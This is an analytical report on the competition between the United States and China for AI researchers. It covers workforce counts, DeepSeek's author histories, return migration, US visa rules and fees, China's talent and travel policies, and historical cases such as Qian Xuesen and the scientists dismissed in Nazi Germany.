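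China has 3.6 AI researchers for every one in the United States, a far larger ratio than the 1.2 to 1 at NeurIPS. But the United States has slightly more researchers per million people, about 41 compared with China's 36.

Such headcounts depend heavily on who counts as an AI researcher. Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* (2025) gave Digital Science's total for China as 30,000 in July 2025. The Chinese workforce is growing quickly, but a rise of 70% in little more than a year seems too fast, so Digital Science has probably changed its definition or the period it covers. *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (zhangxinyue, 2025) describes a separate report with a total close to Digital Science's newer one. That report found that China's AI research workforce grew from under 10,000 in 2015 to 52,000 in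 2024. The Chinese Academy of Sciences had the most researchers, with 3,453, while the technology companies Tencent and Alibaba had 992 and 633.

The American figure looks too low. If 34% of all NeurIPS authors work in the United States, that is about 8,800 people, or 63% of the 14,000 active researchers that Digital Science counts there. The same calculation for China gives 20%. Nearly two-thirds of America's AI researchers are unlikely to have had a paper at one conference in one year. More likely, the database misses many company researchers, or leaves out scientists who use AI but publish mainly in other fields. The true ratio of Chinese to American researchers is probably well below 3.6 to 1.

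## Who builds the leading models

Most of the people in these counts have never trained a frontier model. The labs' own credits show more directly who has. DeepSeek's technical reports list everyone who worked on a model, so researchers can trace the company's staff in unusual detail.

### DeepSeek's authors

In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) looked up the 223 people named on DeepSeek's first five papers, using OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research publications. They treated the institutions listed beside each person's name each year as a career history. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University, published an update that added the papers on two later models, V3.2 and V4.

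| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Ever at an American institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Authors of every paper | 31 | 31 |

More than half of the authors with known affiliations had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. Of those who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China. The update says most of the earlier findings have "sharpened", but the share of authors with American experience rose.

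The records contain mistakes. Many Chinese researchers have identical names in Latin letters, and OpenAlex seems to have merged some of them. According to the 2025 study, DeepSeek's authors have worked at Boston Children's Hospital, a cancer centre in Houston and the drug company Pfizer. The study also shows DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, moving back and forth between China and the United States. Exovera's 2025 profile of the company lists both of his degrees as from Zhejiang University in Hangzhou. The study records Guo Daya, a main author on the R1 paper, as having spent time in Britain and America, but the newsletter College Towns reports that he earned his first degree and his doctorate at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, the latter through a joint programme with Microsoft's Asian laboratory. Four authors have no Chinese affiliation on record, although all four are named on a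 Chinese company's paper.

Errors like these mostly make people look more mobile than they are, so the true share who never left China is probably higher than 54%. The errors may also exaggerate the accomplishments of the 80 authors with American experience. The update calls them the most accomplished group, with an average of 4,108 citations, but merging two people's records combines their citations as well as their institutions.

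Zegart and Johnston also used citations to challenge the common belief that DeepSeek succeeded with inexperienced staff. Liang has said that ability, creativity and passion matter more than experience in the long run. In early 2025 the median DeepSeek author had 249 citations, compared with 338 for the 265 people listed on OpenAI's o1 report. The median was 501 for the 31 people who worked on all five DeepSeek papers, but comparing that figure with OpenAI's sets DeepSeek's core group against OpenAI's whole list. DeepSeek's authors were clearly not beginners, but these figures don't show that they were more experienced than OpenAI's. By 2026 the median had risen to 681, partly because DeepSeek's own papers were cited so often.

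### Why most stay and most return

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed a different group, the 100 researchers of Chinese origin at American institutions in MacroPolo's sample from the 2019 NeurIPS conference. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were in other countries. Allowing for sampling error, the share who stayed was probably between 79% and 92%. Among those who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or doing postdoctoral research.

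Sheehan and Zhuang found that most researchers stayed in America, while the Hoover studies found that most returned to China. Both can be right because Sheehan and Zhuang started with people in America, while the Hoover studies started with the staff of a Chinese company. Suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers work in the United States, 100 of them go home, and 40 of those join the same firm. A study of that firm would find 40 people with American experience, all of whom had returned, even though 900 of the original 1,000 were still in America. A study of Chinese-born staff at Google's headquarters in California would have the opposite bias, because it would leave out the people who had gone home.

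A share of 70.3% is surprisingly low for people who worked for a company in Hangzhou. The rest probably include former staff, interns who went abroad to study, and people with faulty records. The figure is almost no help in estimating how likely a Chinese researcher in America is to leave.

Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (2025), a brief by Zegart and Johnston, nevertheless treats researchers' return to China as a sign that America's talent advantage is shrinking. The 2026 update likewise names retention as a problem for the United States. It adds that spending longer in America didn't make researchers more likely to stay, but only 13 people in the data had spent five years or more there, and all of them had some connection with DeepSeek. The studies better support the update's other concern, that China now produces frontier researchers who never pass through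 the United States. DeepSeek came close to the frontier with staff who had mostly trained in China.

Sheehan and Zhuang's result is limited too, because everyone in their sample was already established in America by 2019. It can't show whether younger researchers will stay, or how many now decide not to come. KrASIA quotes a Chinese doctoral student at the University of Texas who estimated that 30% of the AI researchers around them were returning to China. That is one person's impression, but it concerns a younger group.

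### The staff of American labs

American labs publish less about their staff, and the best counts are for Meta. In June 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, named 11 researchers who were joining a new laboratory to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025) reports that all 11 were immigrants and seven were born in China. A month later Meta made Shengjia Zhao, who had just joined from OpenAI, the laboratory's chief scientist (Wagner, 2025, *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist*).

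Neowin's *Meta's Superintelligence team staffed by 50% Chinese talent, 40% ex-OpenAI* describes a leaked list of 44 people on the team. Half were from China, and three-quarters were first-generation immigrants. NDTV reported the same figures, but both outlets relied on one social media post, which cited an anonymous employee. If the list is genuine, Chinese researchers are probably more common on this team than among NeurIPS authors working in the United States. But Meta was hiring established stars from other labs, so the team may not be typical of the industry.

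There seems to be no reliable count for OpenAI. People sometimes count the Chinese surnames in its published credits, but this counts someone born in California to Chinese parents as coming from China. For xAI, now SpaceX's AI division, the clearest evidence is the founding team of 12 that Elon Musk announced in 2023. At least two of them, Zihang Dai and Guodong Zhang, earned their undergraduate degrees in China. A third, Greg Yang, was born in China but studied at Harvard.

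### Influential returnees

Zihang Dai wrote two well-known papers on language models with Yang Zhilin at Carnegie Mellon. Dai later helped found xAI in America, and Yang founded Moonshot AI in China.

Yang is one of the ten researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who left for China. Of the others, one also founded a company, two took senior jobs at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities. Yang's company, Moonshot, has raised more than a billion dollars, and many American startups build on its models. It also does original research. In written testimony to a US House committee, Kyle Chan describes a Moonshot design that lets a model handle up to a million tokens of text with much less computing power and memory.

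Yao Shunyu left OpenAI and became chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent. Another researcher named Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google, partly because he objected to what Anthropic's executives had said about China. News reports can easily confuse the two, and a catalogue like OpenAlex could easily combine the careers of researchers who share a name.

Stanford SCCEI's *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* counts 31 scientists who returned to China in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022. Among Chinese scientists based in America, the top performers became about three percentage points more likely to return than the others. The difference is small and covers every field of science, but it suggests China isn't just getting back people who failed to find good jobs in America.

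### A small core or a large workforce

Only ten of the 100 researchers left, but one of them built the company behind Kimi K3. If a few people are responsible for most of the progress in AI, where they choose to work matters much more than how many researchers a country has.

The labs' own credits give some support to the idea that a small core of researchers builds the leading models. DeepSeek named 18 of the 194 people on its R1 report as core contributors. OpenAI named just over 20 researchers as foundational to o1, about 8% of the 265 on its list. In the Hoover studies, the 31 people on every DeepSeek paper look like a similar core group.

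However, the number 31 is less significant than it seems. One of the papers, on a coding model, had only 39 authors, so no more than 39 people could have been on every paper. The studies' "Key Team" is essentially the coding team minus eight people. It leaves out anyone who worked on everything except the coding model, however important they were.

Some of the 31 have also left. Anyone on all seven papers must have been on the first five, so these should be the same people as in 2025. LabIndex's *DeepSeek Before V4* reports that three of them, Wang Bingxuan, Ruan Chong and Guo Daya, had left by early 2026. Ruan left in early 2025, before either of the last two papers came out, so DeepSeek evidently keeps crediting people after they leave. The V4 report marks ten of its authors as having left, according to TechNode (2026).

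Competitors behave as if individual researchers matter. *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek* (Wang, 2026) cites a Chinese report that the researcher, Guo, could earn an average of 100 million yuan ($14.7 million) a year at ByteDance, depending on the value of his stock options. That is roughly a hundred times what Epoch AI estimates a junior researcher at DeepSeek earns. But Guo's pay reflects his value to ByteDance, which may be much greater than his contribution to China's progress. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* lists Tencent, ByteDance, Xiaomi and DeepRoute as the companies that hired DeepSeek's core contributors. All four are Chinese, so these moves did not change how many good researchers China has.

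DeepSeek has also needed more and more people. Its V2 report listed 105 people under research and engineering in May 2024, and its V4 report listed nearly 300 two years later. The V3 report also credited 30 people for labelling data and 17 for business and compliance work. A few people may choose the direction, but they depend on many others to build the software, prepare the data and keep thousands of chips running.

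In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes a broader case for a large workforce. He studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which can improve almost every industry. Most of the economic gain from such a technology comes from using it rather than making it. But factories and offices have to reorganise their work around it, which can take decades and requires many engineers of ordinary ability. Ding argues that the country that trains the most of these engineers, and connects them well with industry, grows fastest and eventually becomes more powerful.

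In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals and Britain had many of the best scientists. Yet the United States trained mechanical engineers more widely, spread machine tools through more of its industries and overtook Britain. In the 1980s, Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. Ding argues that Japan fell short because it trained too few software engineers and was slower to use computers across its economy.

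Ding's theory rests on a few historical cases, and the countries in them differed in many other ways. The United States also had a huge domestic market and plentiful resources, and Japan's property and stock markets crashed in the early 1990s. AI may spread faster than machine tools did, since a company can rent a model over the internet on the day it comes out. If a better model gave a country a quick military advantage, slower gains across the economy might come too late to matter.

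A small core of researchers could determine who builds the best model, while a large workforce determines which country gains the most from AI. The two views conflict over how much a lead of a few months matters. If Ding is right, such a lead does little for national power by itself, and governments should worry less about a few hundred elite researchers and more about whether hospitals, factories and ministries can hire people who know how to use AI.

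Departures are one test of how much the core matters. If a few people decide a lab's success, DeepSeek should fall behind after losing them, and Tencent and ByteDance should improve by more than their spending on chips would predict. V4 came out in April 2026, too soon after Guo left to show much. Later models will also be hard to interpret, because DeepSeek has other problems. According to ChinaTalk, it was short of computing power and cash, so it postponed the training that would let V4 generate images and other media, and it sought outside money both to train larger models and to keep its staff. A better study would compare many labs with similar computing power but different numbers of star researchers and ordinary engineers.

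Testing Ding's argument requires data on productivity and on how widely companies use AI, which benchmark scores don't measure. Open-weight models make countries easier to compare, because a manufacturer in Germany or Brazil can download them as easily as one in China. If Ding is right, the countries that gain most from these models over the next decade will be those with the most engineers who can adapt them, even if none of those engineers has trained a frontier model.

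## How immigration and exit rules move researchers

About two-thirds of the NeurIPS authors working in the United States earned their first degree abroad. Many of them came for a doctorate and then needed at least one more visa, and eventually a green card, to stay. The rules at each step therefore affect most of the country's published AI researchers. China has few foreign researchers to admit, and its government focuses on bringing Chinese researchers home and keeping them there.

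### From student visa to green card

The table gives approximate times and government fees at 2025 rates. Lawyers can add several thousand dollars at the later steps.

| Step | Time | Government fees | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student visa (F-1) | Weeks or months to obtain | $535 | Refusal at the consulate |
| Doctorate | Five or six years | None | Finishing it |
| Work after graduation | Up to three years | About $500 for each of two permits | The permit runs out |
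| H-1B work visa | Up to six years | $2,000 to $5,000 | A yearly lottery |
| O-1 work visa | Three years, renewable | About $1,700 | Proving "extraordinary ability" |
| Green card | One year to more than ten | About $2,800 | Limits by country of birth |

American universities usually pay the tuition and living costs of doctoral students in computer science, so money is rarely the main problem at the start. But student visa applicants must convince a consular officer that they don't intend to settle in America, which is awkward for those who hope to work there.

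Foreign students in the United States can work for a year after graduating under a scheme called optional practical training, and science and engineering graduates can work for two more. Nearly a quarter of the people on this two-year extension in 2023 were Chinese, according to Simon (2026) in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, a brief for the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank.

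To keep a graduate for longer, a company usually applies for an H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers. The government offers 65,000 of these a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees. Universities and many non-profit laboratories are exempt from the limit, so a new professor can skip the lottery that a new employee of OpenAI may have to enter.

In the H-1B visa lotteries for fiscal years 2024 to 2026, between 25% and 35% of entries won. A graduate with three years of work permission can usually enter three times, which gives a 66% chance of winning at least once if the odds are 30% each time. In 2026 the Department of Homeland Security began giving better-paid applicants more entries. It projected odds of about 61% for the top of four wage levels and 15% for the bottom one. Over three tries, those odds would give a 94% chance at the top level and 39% at the bottom. An AI lab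 that pays a junior researcher $350,000 easily reaches the top level, but a start-up may not pay enough to do so.

The O-1 visa has no lottery and no yearly limit, but applicants need evidence such as prizes, influential papers or unusually high pay. A well-cited researcher may qualify soon after a doctorate, but someone whose best work is an unpublished training method will find it harder.

Green cards take longer for people from large countries, because people born in any one country can normally receive no more than 7% of the yearly total. At the start of 2026, in the usual category for people with advanced degrees, the government had reached cases from 2021 for people born in China and from 2013 for people born in India. Unlike the deemed-export rules, this limit depends on birthplace, so a Canadian citizen born in China waits in the Chinese queue. While they wait, workers can extend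 an H-1B beyond six years, but changing jobs or starting a company is harder.

Most Chinese students who earn doctorates in the United States stay there. Simon cites official data showing that 83% of those who earned science and engineering doctorates in 2017–19 were still in the country in 2023. Among earlier graduates, 85–95% were still there after five years.

America seems to lose more people before they arrive than after. Chinese enrolment at all levels of American higher education peaked at 372,000 in 2019, and Simon's figures imply about 266,000 in 2024–25, a fall of more than a quarter. The pandemic and better universities in China probably explain part of the fall. The total includes undergraduates in every subject, so the fall among future AI researchers could be larger or smaller.

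### The 2020 proclamation on graduate students

In May 2020 President Trump signed Proclamation 10043, which bars Chinese citizens from coming to the United States for graduate study or research if they have ties to organisations that support China's "military-civil fusion", the policy of putting civilian technology to military use. Undergraduates are exempt. The government hasn't published a full list of the organisations, but universities generally assume that Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology, which both do a lot of defence research, are among them.

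Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated in 2021 that the proclamation could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 of the roughly 19,000 Chinese students who start American graduate programmes in science and engineering each year, or 16–26%. Consulates refused nearly 2,000 applicants under the proclamation in fiscal year 2021. It probably kept out more people than that, since those who expect a refusal may not apply.

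The Biden administration kept the proclamation. In November 2026 Damien Ma, who co-wrote the Carnegie talent study, called for its repeal in a Washington Post essay that 凤凰网 summarises. He argued that America's rapid progress in frontier AI depends heavily on top researchers from China.

Trump also tried in 2025 to stop foreign students from attending Harvard. A court blocked the order, which has since expired, and by October 2026 appeals judges were asking whether they still needed to rule on it, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Questions Need To Rule On Expired Harvard Visa Ban*. Some applicants may have gone elsewhere anyway, because they had to choose a university before knowing how the lawsuit would end.

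### The $100,000 charge and the $103,265 fee

In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 charge on new H-1B visas, arguing that companies used the visas to replace Americans with cheaper workers. On 8 June 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts struck down the charge as a tax Congress had never authorised. Raymond (2026) reports in *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling* that the appeals court in Boston left that ruling in force in July, and that few employers had paid the charge.

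Trump has extended the $100,000 H-1B visa fee to 21 September 2027, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026). The extension matters only if the government wins its appeal of a ruling against the fee. A second appeal concerns a challenge by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that another judge rejected. Both cases were pending when Trump announced the extension, according to Geo News' *Trump extends push for $100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026).

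The administration is also trying to charge employers through an ordinary regulation. The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), published on 25 August, proposes a fee of $103,265 on top of the existing ones. The proposal relies on a law that lets the department recover the cost of its immigration services, which may answer the judge's objection. But the fee would be at least 20 times what employers used to pay, and part of it would cover other departments' costs, so it would probably face a lawsuit too. It was still a proposal in late September.

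The two charges would apply to different people. The 2025 charge exempts foreigners already in the country on student visas, so it mostly misses the new doctoral graduates whom AI labs hire. The proposed fee would cover them, because it applies to every petition that counts towards the yearly limit. Mullick (2026) warns in *U.S. proposes $103,265 fee for new H-1B cap-subject petitions* of higher costs for graduates. Universities would do better under the proposed fee because their petitions do not count towards the limit, while the 2025 charge applies when they hire a professor from abroad.

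Large AI labs could afford a fee of $103,265, which is about 10% of three years' salary for a researcher on $350,000 a year. For an engineer on $120,000 it is 29%, so the fee would hurt start-ups much more than OpenAI or Google. It would also push employers towards the O-1 visa for anyone with a strong enough record, leaving promising researchers who haven't yet proved themselves most at risk.

### Causal studies of visa limits

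Companies may find other ways to employ people who can't get visas, so a fall in visas alone doesn't show how much a restriction harms a country. Britta Glennon, an economist at the Wharton School, studied American multinational companies in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, first released in 2020. She compared companies that depended heavily on H-1B workers with companies that didn't, before and after the yearly limit on H-1B visas fell from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004. She also used the lotteries of 2007 and 2008, in which chance decided how many of a company's applicants got visas.

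Both designs showed that companies hired more people abroad when they couldn't bring workers in. Glennon estimates that they added about 0.4 foreign employees for each visa they failed to get, and about 0.9 at the most international companies. The growth was concentrated in Canada, India and China. Something similar may be happening now. Geo News reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, is moving to expand in India after the latest changes to visa rules.

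These jobs don't necessarily weaken the American lead in AI, because a researcher at Google's Toronto office can use Google's chips and improve Google's models. But a laboratory abroad also trains people whom local companies can hire. Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing is the best-known example. He Kaiming and his colleagues wrote the most-cited research paper of this century there, and the laboratory helped train DeepSeek's Guo Daya.

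Glennon's data also come from a period well before modern language models, and most H-1B workers aren't researchers. An AI lab that badly wants a particular scientist may work harder to get them an O-1 visa, or open an office where they live.

*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon, Murciano-Goroff and Xiao, 2024) used career histories to compare researchers with Chinese names to other researchers, before and after relations between the United States and China worsened. It found that between 2016 and 2019, Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to enrol in an American doctoral programme. Those who did enrol became 4% less likely to stay in the United States after graduating.

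The students who avoided the United States became more likely to go to other English-speaking countries, which suggests that something about the United States put them off, rather than that better universities and jobs in China kept them at home. This happened before the 2020 proclamation, so political hostility seems to have deterred students even without a formal ban. The effect on who comes was much larger than the effect on who stays, which fits the official figures on enrolment and graduates.

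Economists disagree about how much H-1B workers add to innovation. William Kerr and William Lincoln found in 2010 that when the government admitted more of these workers, patenting rose in the cities that relied on them most, mainly because of the immigrants' own patents. Doran, Gelber and Isen studied visa lotteries from the mid-2000s and found that winning an extra visa had little effect on a company's patents. The visa holder mostly took the place of another worker, so the company's workforce didn't grow.

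Both results could be right. A company that loses the lottery can hire someone similar who is already in the country, but the country can't replace all its immigrants that way. An ordinary programmer is also probably easier to replace than someone who has trained a frontier model.

### What the 89% figure counts

According to Stanford HAI, 89% fewer AI researchers and developers now move to the United States than in 2017, and the number fell by 80% in the latest year. For every 100 who moved in 2017, about 55 moved in the year before the latest and 11 in the latest, so about half of the decline happened in a single year. The Next Web instead reports that 80% of the decline came in the latest year, which would mean a fall from about 82 to 11 that year.

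Policy alone can hardly explain a drop from 55 to 11. The $100,000 charge began only in September 2025 and exempted people already in the country as students. Chinese enrolment took about five years to fall by just over a quarter.

One possible explanation is that career databases usually rely on online profiles and publications, which reflect a move only months or years later, so the latest year tends to look too low. Another is that the figure subtracts departures, although Stanford HAI's wording suggests that it counts only arrivals. A net figure can change much more than arrivals do. If arrivals fall from 1,000 to 800 while departures rise from 500 to 700, the net gain falls by 80%, from 500 to 100, although arrivals fall by only 20%.

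Some evidence suggests that net migration of top AI workers to the United States has become small. The research company Zeki Data found in 2025 that about as many were leaving the country as arriving, according to Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain*. ThePrint reports that India had a net outflow of 16.9 in 2025 on the scale used by Stanford HAI's index, Canada 7.1 and Germany 2.4.

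The Carnegie study's net American gain of 2,145 researchers is a total built up over decades, so it is compatible with the 89% figure. If the 2,300 foreign-trained researchers it found in the United States had arrived evenly over 20 years, 115 would have come each year. An 89% fall would cut the next year's arrivals to about 13 and leave the total only 4% lower than it otherwise would have been. Carnegie would still report a large net gain, which would start to shrink only when departures and retirements exceeded arrivals.

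Stanford HAI also says the United States has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, while China leads among NeurIPS authors and in Digital Science's counts of researchers. Stanford HAI's count includes developers, many of whom work for companies and never publish, so it probably captures more of America's strength.

Far fewer AI researchers are probably moving to the United States now than in 2017. The exact figure of 89% is much less certain, at least until another year of data confirms the most recent drop.

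### China's grants, visas and travel limits

China has long tried to bring its scientists home. The Young Thousand Talents programme, which began around 2011, offered researchers under about 40 a one-time payment of 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) and 1 to 3 million yuan for their research. Shi, Liu and Wang reported in *Science* in 2023 that it attracted very good scientists, but that the very best tended to turn the offers down. Those who returned published more papers as senior author than similar scientists who stayed abroad, mainly because they had more money and larger teams.

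If the same is true in AI, grants are useful for building up university laboratories but may not bring back someone who already runs a team at OpenAI, and companies can offer more. In The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026), Damien Ma attributes the change in where researchers work to both push and pull factors, including pay in a "formidable" Chinese AI industry. Stan reports that Chinese AI and chip companies are giving their engineers shares to keep them. These shares became more attractive after MiniMax and Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, because employees at other companies could see a way to turn theirs into cash.

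Foreigners are much harder for China to attract. Very few of the NeurIPS authors working there in 2025 had earned their first degree abroad. China offers foreign scientists lucrative research grants, according to The Straits Times, and in October 2025 it introduced the K visa for young science and technology graduates. Applicants don't need an invitation from a Chinese employer, so in that respect the visa is easier to get than an H-1B. It is too early to judge its effect.

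Many Chinese labs work in Chinese, which is an obstacle for foreign researchers. China rarely grants permanent residence, and foreigners may dislike its restrictions on the internet. Many Chinese internet users complained that the government was inviting in competitors with the K visa while young people struggled to find work. China also needs foreign researchers less than the United States does, because its own universities produce so many.

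China also restricts travel abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and their meetings afterwards. Officials feared that travellers might reveal secrets, or that the American authorities might detain them. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees couldn't travel freely because the company's owner was holding their passports.

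Such limits probably contribute very little to China's 69% retention rate. They seem to affect senior people and the staff of a few companies, while the Carnegie sample includes thousands of students and academics. But the limits may matter more for the small group who build frontier models, because they can prevent an engineer from leaving for a job at a company such as Anthropic.

China's exit rules may also discourage some researchers abroad from returning home. A researcher in California who is considering a job at DeepSeek has to ask whether they could still leave China to visit family in America, attend a conference or move back if they changed their mind. Those who stay away are likely to be the people with the best offers abroad. Tightening the rules could help China keep the researchers it has but make it harder to recruit others.

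### Canada, Britain, Singapore and the Gulf

Canada is one alternative for people who can't or don't want to go to the United States. In July 2023 it offered 10,000 work permits to people who held American H-1B visas, and applicants filled the quota within two days. In November 2025 it announced C$1.7 billion to recruit more than 1,000 researchers from abroad, an average of up to C$1.7 million each. Yet Canada had a net outflow of AI talent in 2025, which suggests that many of its researchers still leave. It can give a researcher residence quickly, but its companies have less computing power and pay lower salaries than the largest American labs.

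Britain's Global Talent visa doesn't require a job offer. It cost about £6,000 for five years at 2025 rates, most of it a charge for using the health service. That is far less than the proposed American fee, though researchers often have to pay the British cost themselves. In June 2025 the British government announced a £54 million fund to bring in 60 to 80 researchers and team members. The fund is generous per person, but far smaller in total than the Canadian plan.

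Singapore's most flexible visa lasts five years and usually requires a salary of at least S$30,000 a month (about $23,000), so it suits established researchers better than recent graduates. The United Arab Emirates offers ten-year visas and charges no income tax. The 2025 edition of Stanford's AI Index used LinkedIn profiles to estimate the Emirates' net gain in 2024 at about four AI workers per 10,000 LinkedIn members, one of the highest rates in the world. The country is small, so a high rate doesn't mean a large number of people.

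None of these countries is close to overtaking the United States or China in frontier models. They affect the contest mainly by giving researchers more options. A Chinese student whom the United States refuses may go to Toronto or Singapore rather than stay in Beijing, and could later work for an American company there.

### Open immigration and its critics

Simon argues that openness is the main strength of the American system. Universities attract good students from everywhere, companies hire most of those who graduate, and the results of their work stay in the country even if some of them leave. He argues that restrictions may weaken China a little but damage the United States more, because its laboratories depend on foreigners.

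The production function from earlier can give a rough estimate of the effect of researchers leaving. With σ at 1 and compute weighted at two-thirds, losing every NeurIPS author with a Chinese first degree, 36% of the American total, would lower American research effort by 14%. If they all moved to China, Chinese research effort would rise by 9%. The loss could be smaller at the most important labs. 凤凰网 cites an analysis by The Economist that found 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had a degree from a Chinese university. Losing that share of researchers would lower research effort by about 5%. Both estimates would be far too low if those who left included a lab's best scientists.

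Critics can reply that a country may lose more by training one top scientist who goes home to a rival, such as Moonshot AI's founder, Yang Zhilin, than it gains from dozens of ordinary graduates. But nobody could have identified Yang in advance, and a rule strict enough to keep him out would also have excluded many of the Chinese-born researchers whom Meta hired for its superintelligence team. He might also have founded a good company without studying in America.

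The security case for limits is that researchers may steal technology or be pressured into handing it over. Chinese law requires citizens to assist the intelligence services, and researchers with relatives in China may find it hard to refuse a request. Some Chinese universities work closely with the armed forces. Supporters of Proclamation 10043 argue that the government should not train people who are likely to use their skills on weapons, and that officials can't tell which students will do so. Simon accepts that theft and illicit technology transfer are real risks and favours tighter controls in sensitive fields.

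The best argument against a visa ban is that it protects secrets poorly. It excludes students years before they would have access to anything valuable, and most university research is public. If 83 of every 100 Chinese doctoral graduates stay in the United States, a general ban loses 83 workers to prevent 17 from returning to China, few of whom would take anything secret with them. A lab can instead restrict access to its model weights and most valuable methods regardless of nationality, which also protects it against Americans who steal for money.

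Averages are less reassuring if a single theft could cost billions of dollars or erase a lead of several months. Even then, the danger comes from the few people with access to the most valuable secrets, so checking them closely makes more sense than refusing thousands of students. Proclamation 10043 is narrower than a general ban, and excluding people who work on weapons for the Chinese military is easy to defend, but it is harder to justify excluding someone for an undergraduate degree from Harbin, especially when the government doesn't explain which institutions the proclamation covers.

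A student who starts a doctorate in 2027 will probably finish around 2032, so new limits on students can have little effect on the American lead before then. Rules for researchers who are already trained, such as the H-1B fee and the green card queue, can affect the labs within months. If the next few years are decisive, as many AI companies believe, the government could do more for the American lead by making it easier for experienced researchers to stay than by changing who may begin a degree.

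## What happens to countries that drive scientists out

Dan Kimball, under secretary of the navy in 1950, called the American government's treatment of Qian Xuesen "the stupidest thing this country ever did". Qian was a Chinese rocket scientist who had helped to found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. The army withdrew his security clearance in June 1950 because it suspected him of communist sympathies, which nobody ever proved, and officials arrested him that September. The government ordered his deportation but kept him in Los Angeles County for years, partly so that his technical knowledge would go out of date. It let him leave for China in 1955, reportedly in exchange for captured American airmen.

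### What Qian built in China

Within a year of his return, Qian was running the Fifth Academy, China's new missile research organisation. Its first missile, a copy of the Soviet R-2, flew in November 1960. The first one Chinese engineers designed themselves, the DF-2, failed in March 1962 and succeeded in June 1964. Two years later China flew a missile with a live nuclear warhead, and in 1970 it became the fifth country to launch a satellite.

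Qian's main contribution was leadership. Erickson (2014) writes in *China's space development history* that Qian set the technical direction for the first generation of missiles, taught his staff the theory they needed and persuaded Mao Zedong and Premier Zhou Enlai to pay for the work. In 1962 he promoted putting every task in a project on one chart, a planning method the US Navy had used for its Polaris missile. Erickson thinks this gave China an advantage that even the Soviet Union lacked, although political turmoil interrupted the method's use from 1966 to 1978.

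Qian had a lot of help. About 100 other Western-trained scientists returned to China around the same time. The Soviet Union supplied two R-1 missiles, copies of the German V-2, and later 11 R-2s and 100 experts. By 1961 China had 14 missile factories with more than 15,000 employees. During the famine of those years, the armed forces sent the academy's scientists extra food. Mao had approved a nuclear weapons programme in January 1955, nine months before Qian arrived, so China would have wanted missiles even without him.

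China's aircraft industry had much less political protection than its missile program and did much worse, which suggests that state support mattered more than any one scientist. But Erickson also credits Qian with getting missiles put ahead of aircraft, so some of that support was his doing. Qian objected to the title "father of missiles" because such projects take huge numbers of people. Chinese newspapers and biographers promoted the title much more after the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, when the Communist Party needed a loyal scientist as a national hero.

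Without Qian, China would probably still have built long-range missiles, but later and with more mistakes. Nobody can say how much later, because we can't observe what China would have done without him. Economists have instead looked for cases in which some groups lost scientists and similar groups didn't.

### People and buildings in Nazi Germany

The closest historical test of whether scientists or equipment matter more comes from German and Austrian universities. In April 1933 the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish civil servants, including university professors. Some departments lost nobody, while Göttingen's mathematics department, among the best in the world, lost more than half its members. A few years later, Allied bombs destroyed some departments' buildings and left others standing. Neither the Nazis nor the bomber crews chose departments for their scientific prospects,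 so differences in later output probably reflect the losses themselves.

Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared the effects of losing scientists with those of losing buildings and equipment. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, while losing 10% of its buildings and equipment reduced it by 0.05. A standard deviation measures how much output normally varies. The loss of star scientists did the most damage. The bombed departments recovered, but those that had lost scientists were still behind decades later.

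Departments that lost good scientists later hired weaker ones, which seems to be the main reason the damage lasted. Their doctoral students also did worse. But losing colleagues in their own department doesn't seem to have made the scientists who stayed less productive.

This is strong evidence that people mattered more than buildings in the science of the time, but weaker evidence about equipment in general, because a chemist or mathematician in the 1930s didn't need much of it. *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, 2021) examined fires, floods and explosions in more recent laboratories and found a large and persistent fall in output among scientists who lost specialised equipment.

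### The chemists who went to America

The United States gained some of the scientists Germany drove out. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) traces all 535 chemistry professors and postdoctoral fellows at German and Austrian universities. The Nazis dismissed 93 of them (17.4%), of whom 26 went on to work in the United States and 26 in Britain.

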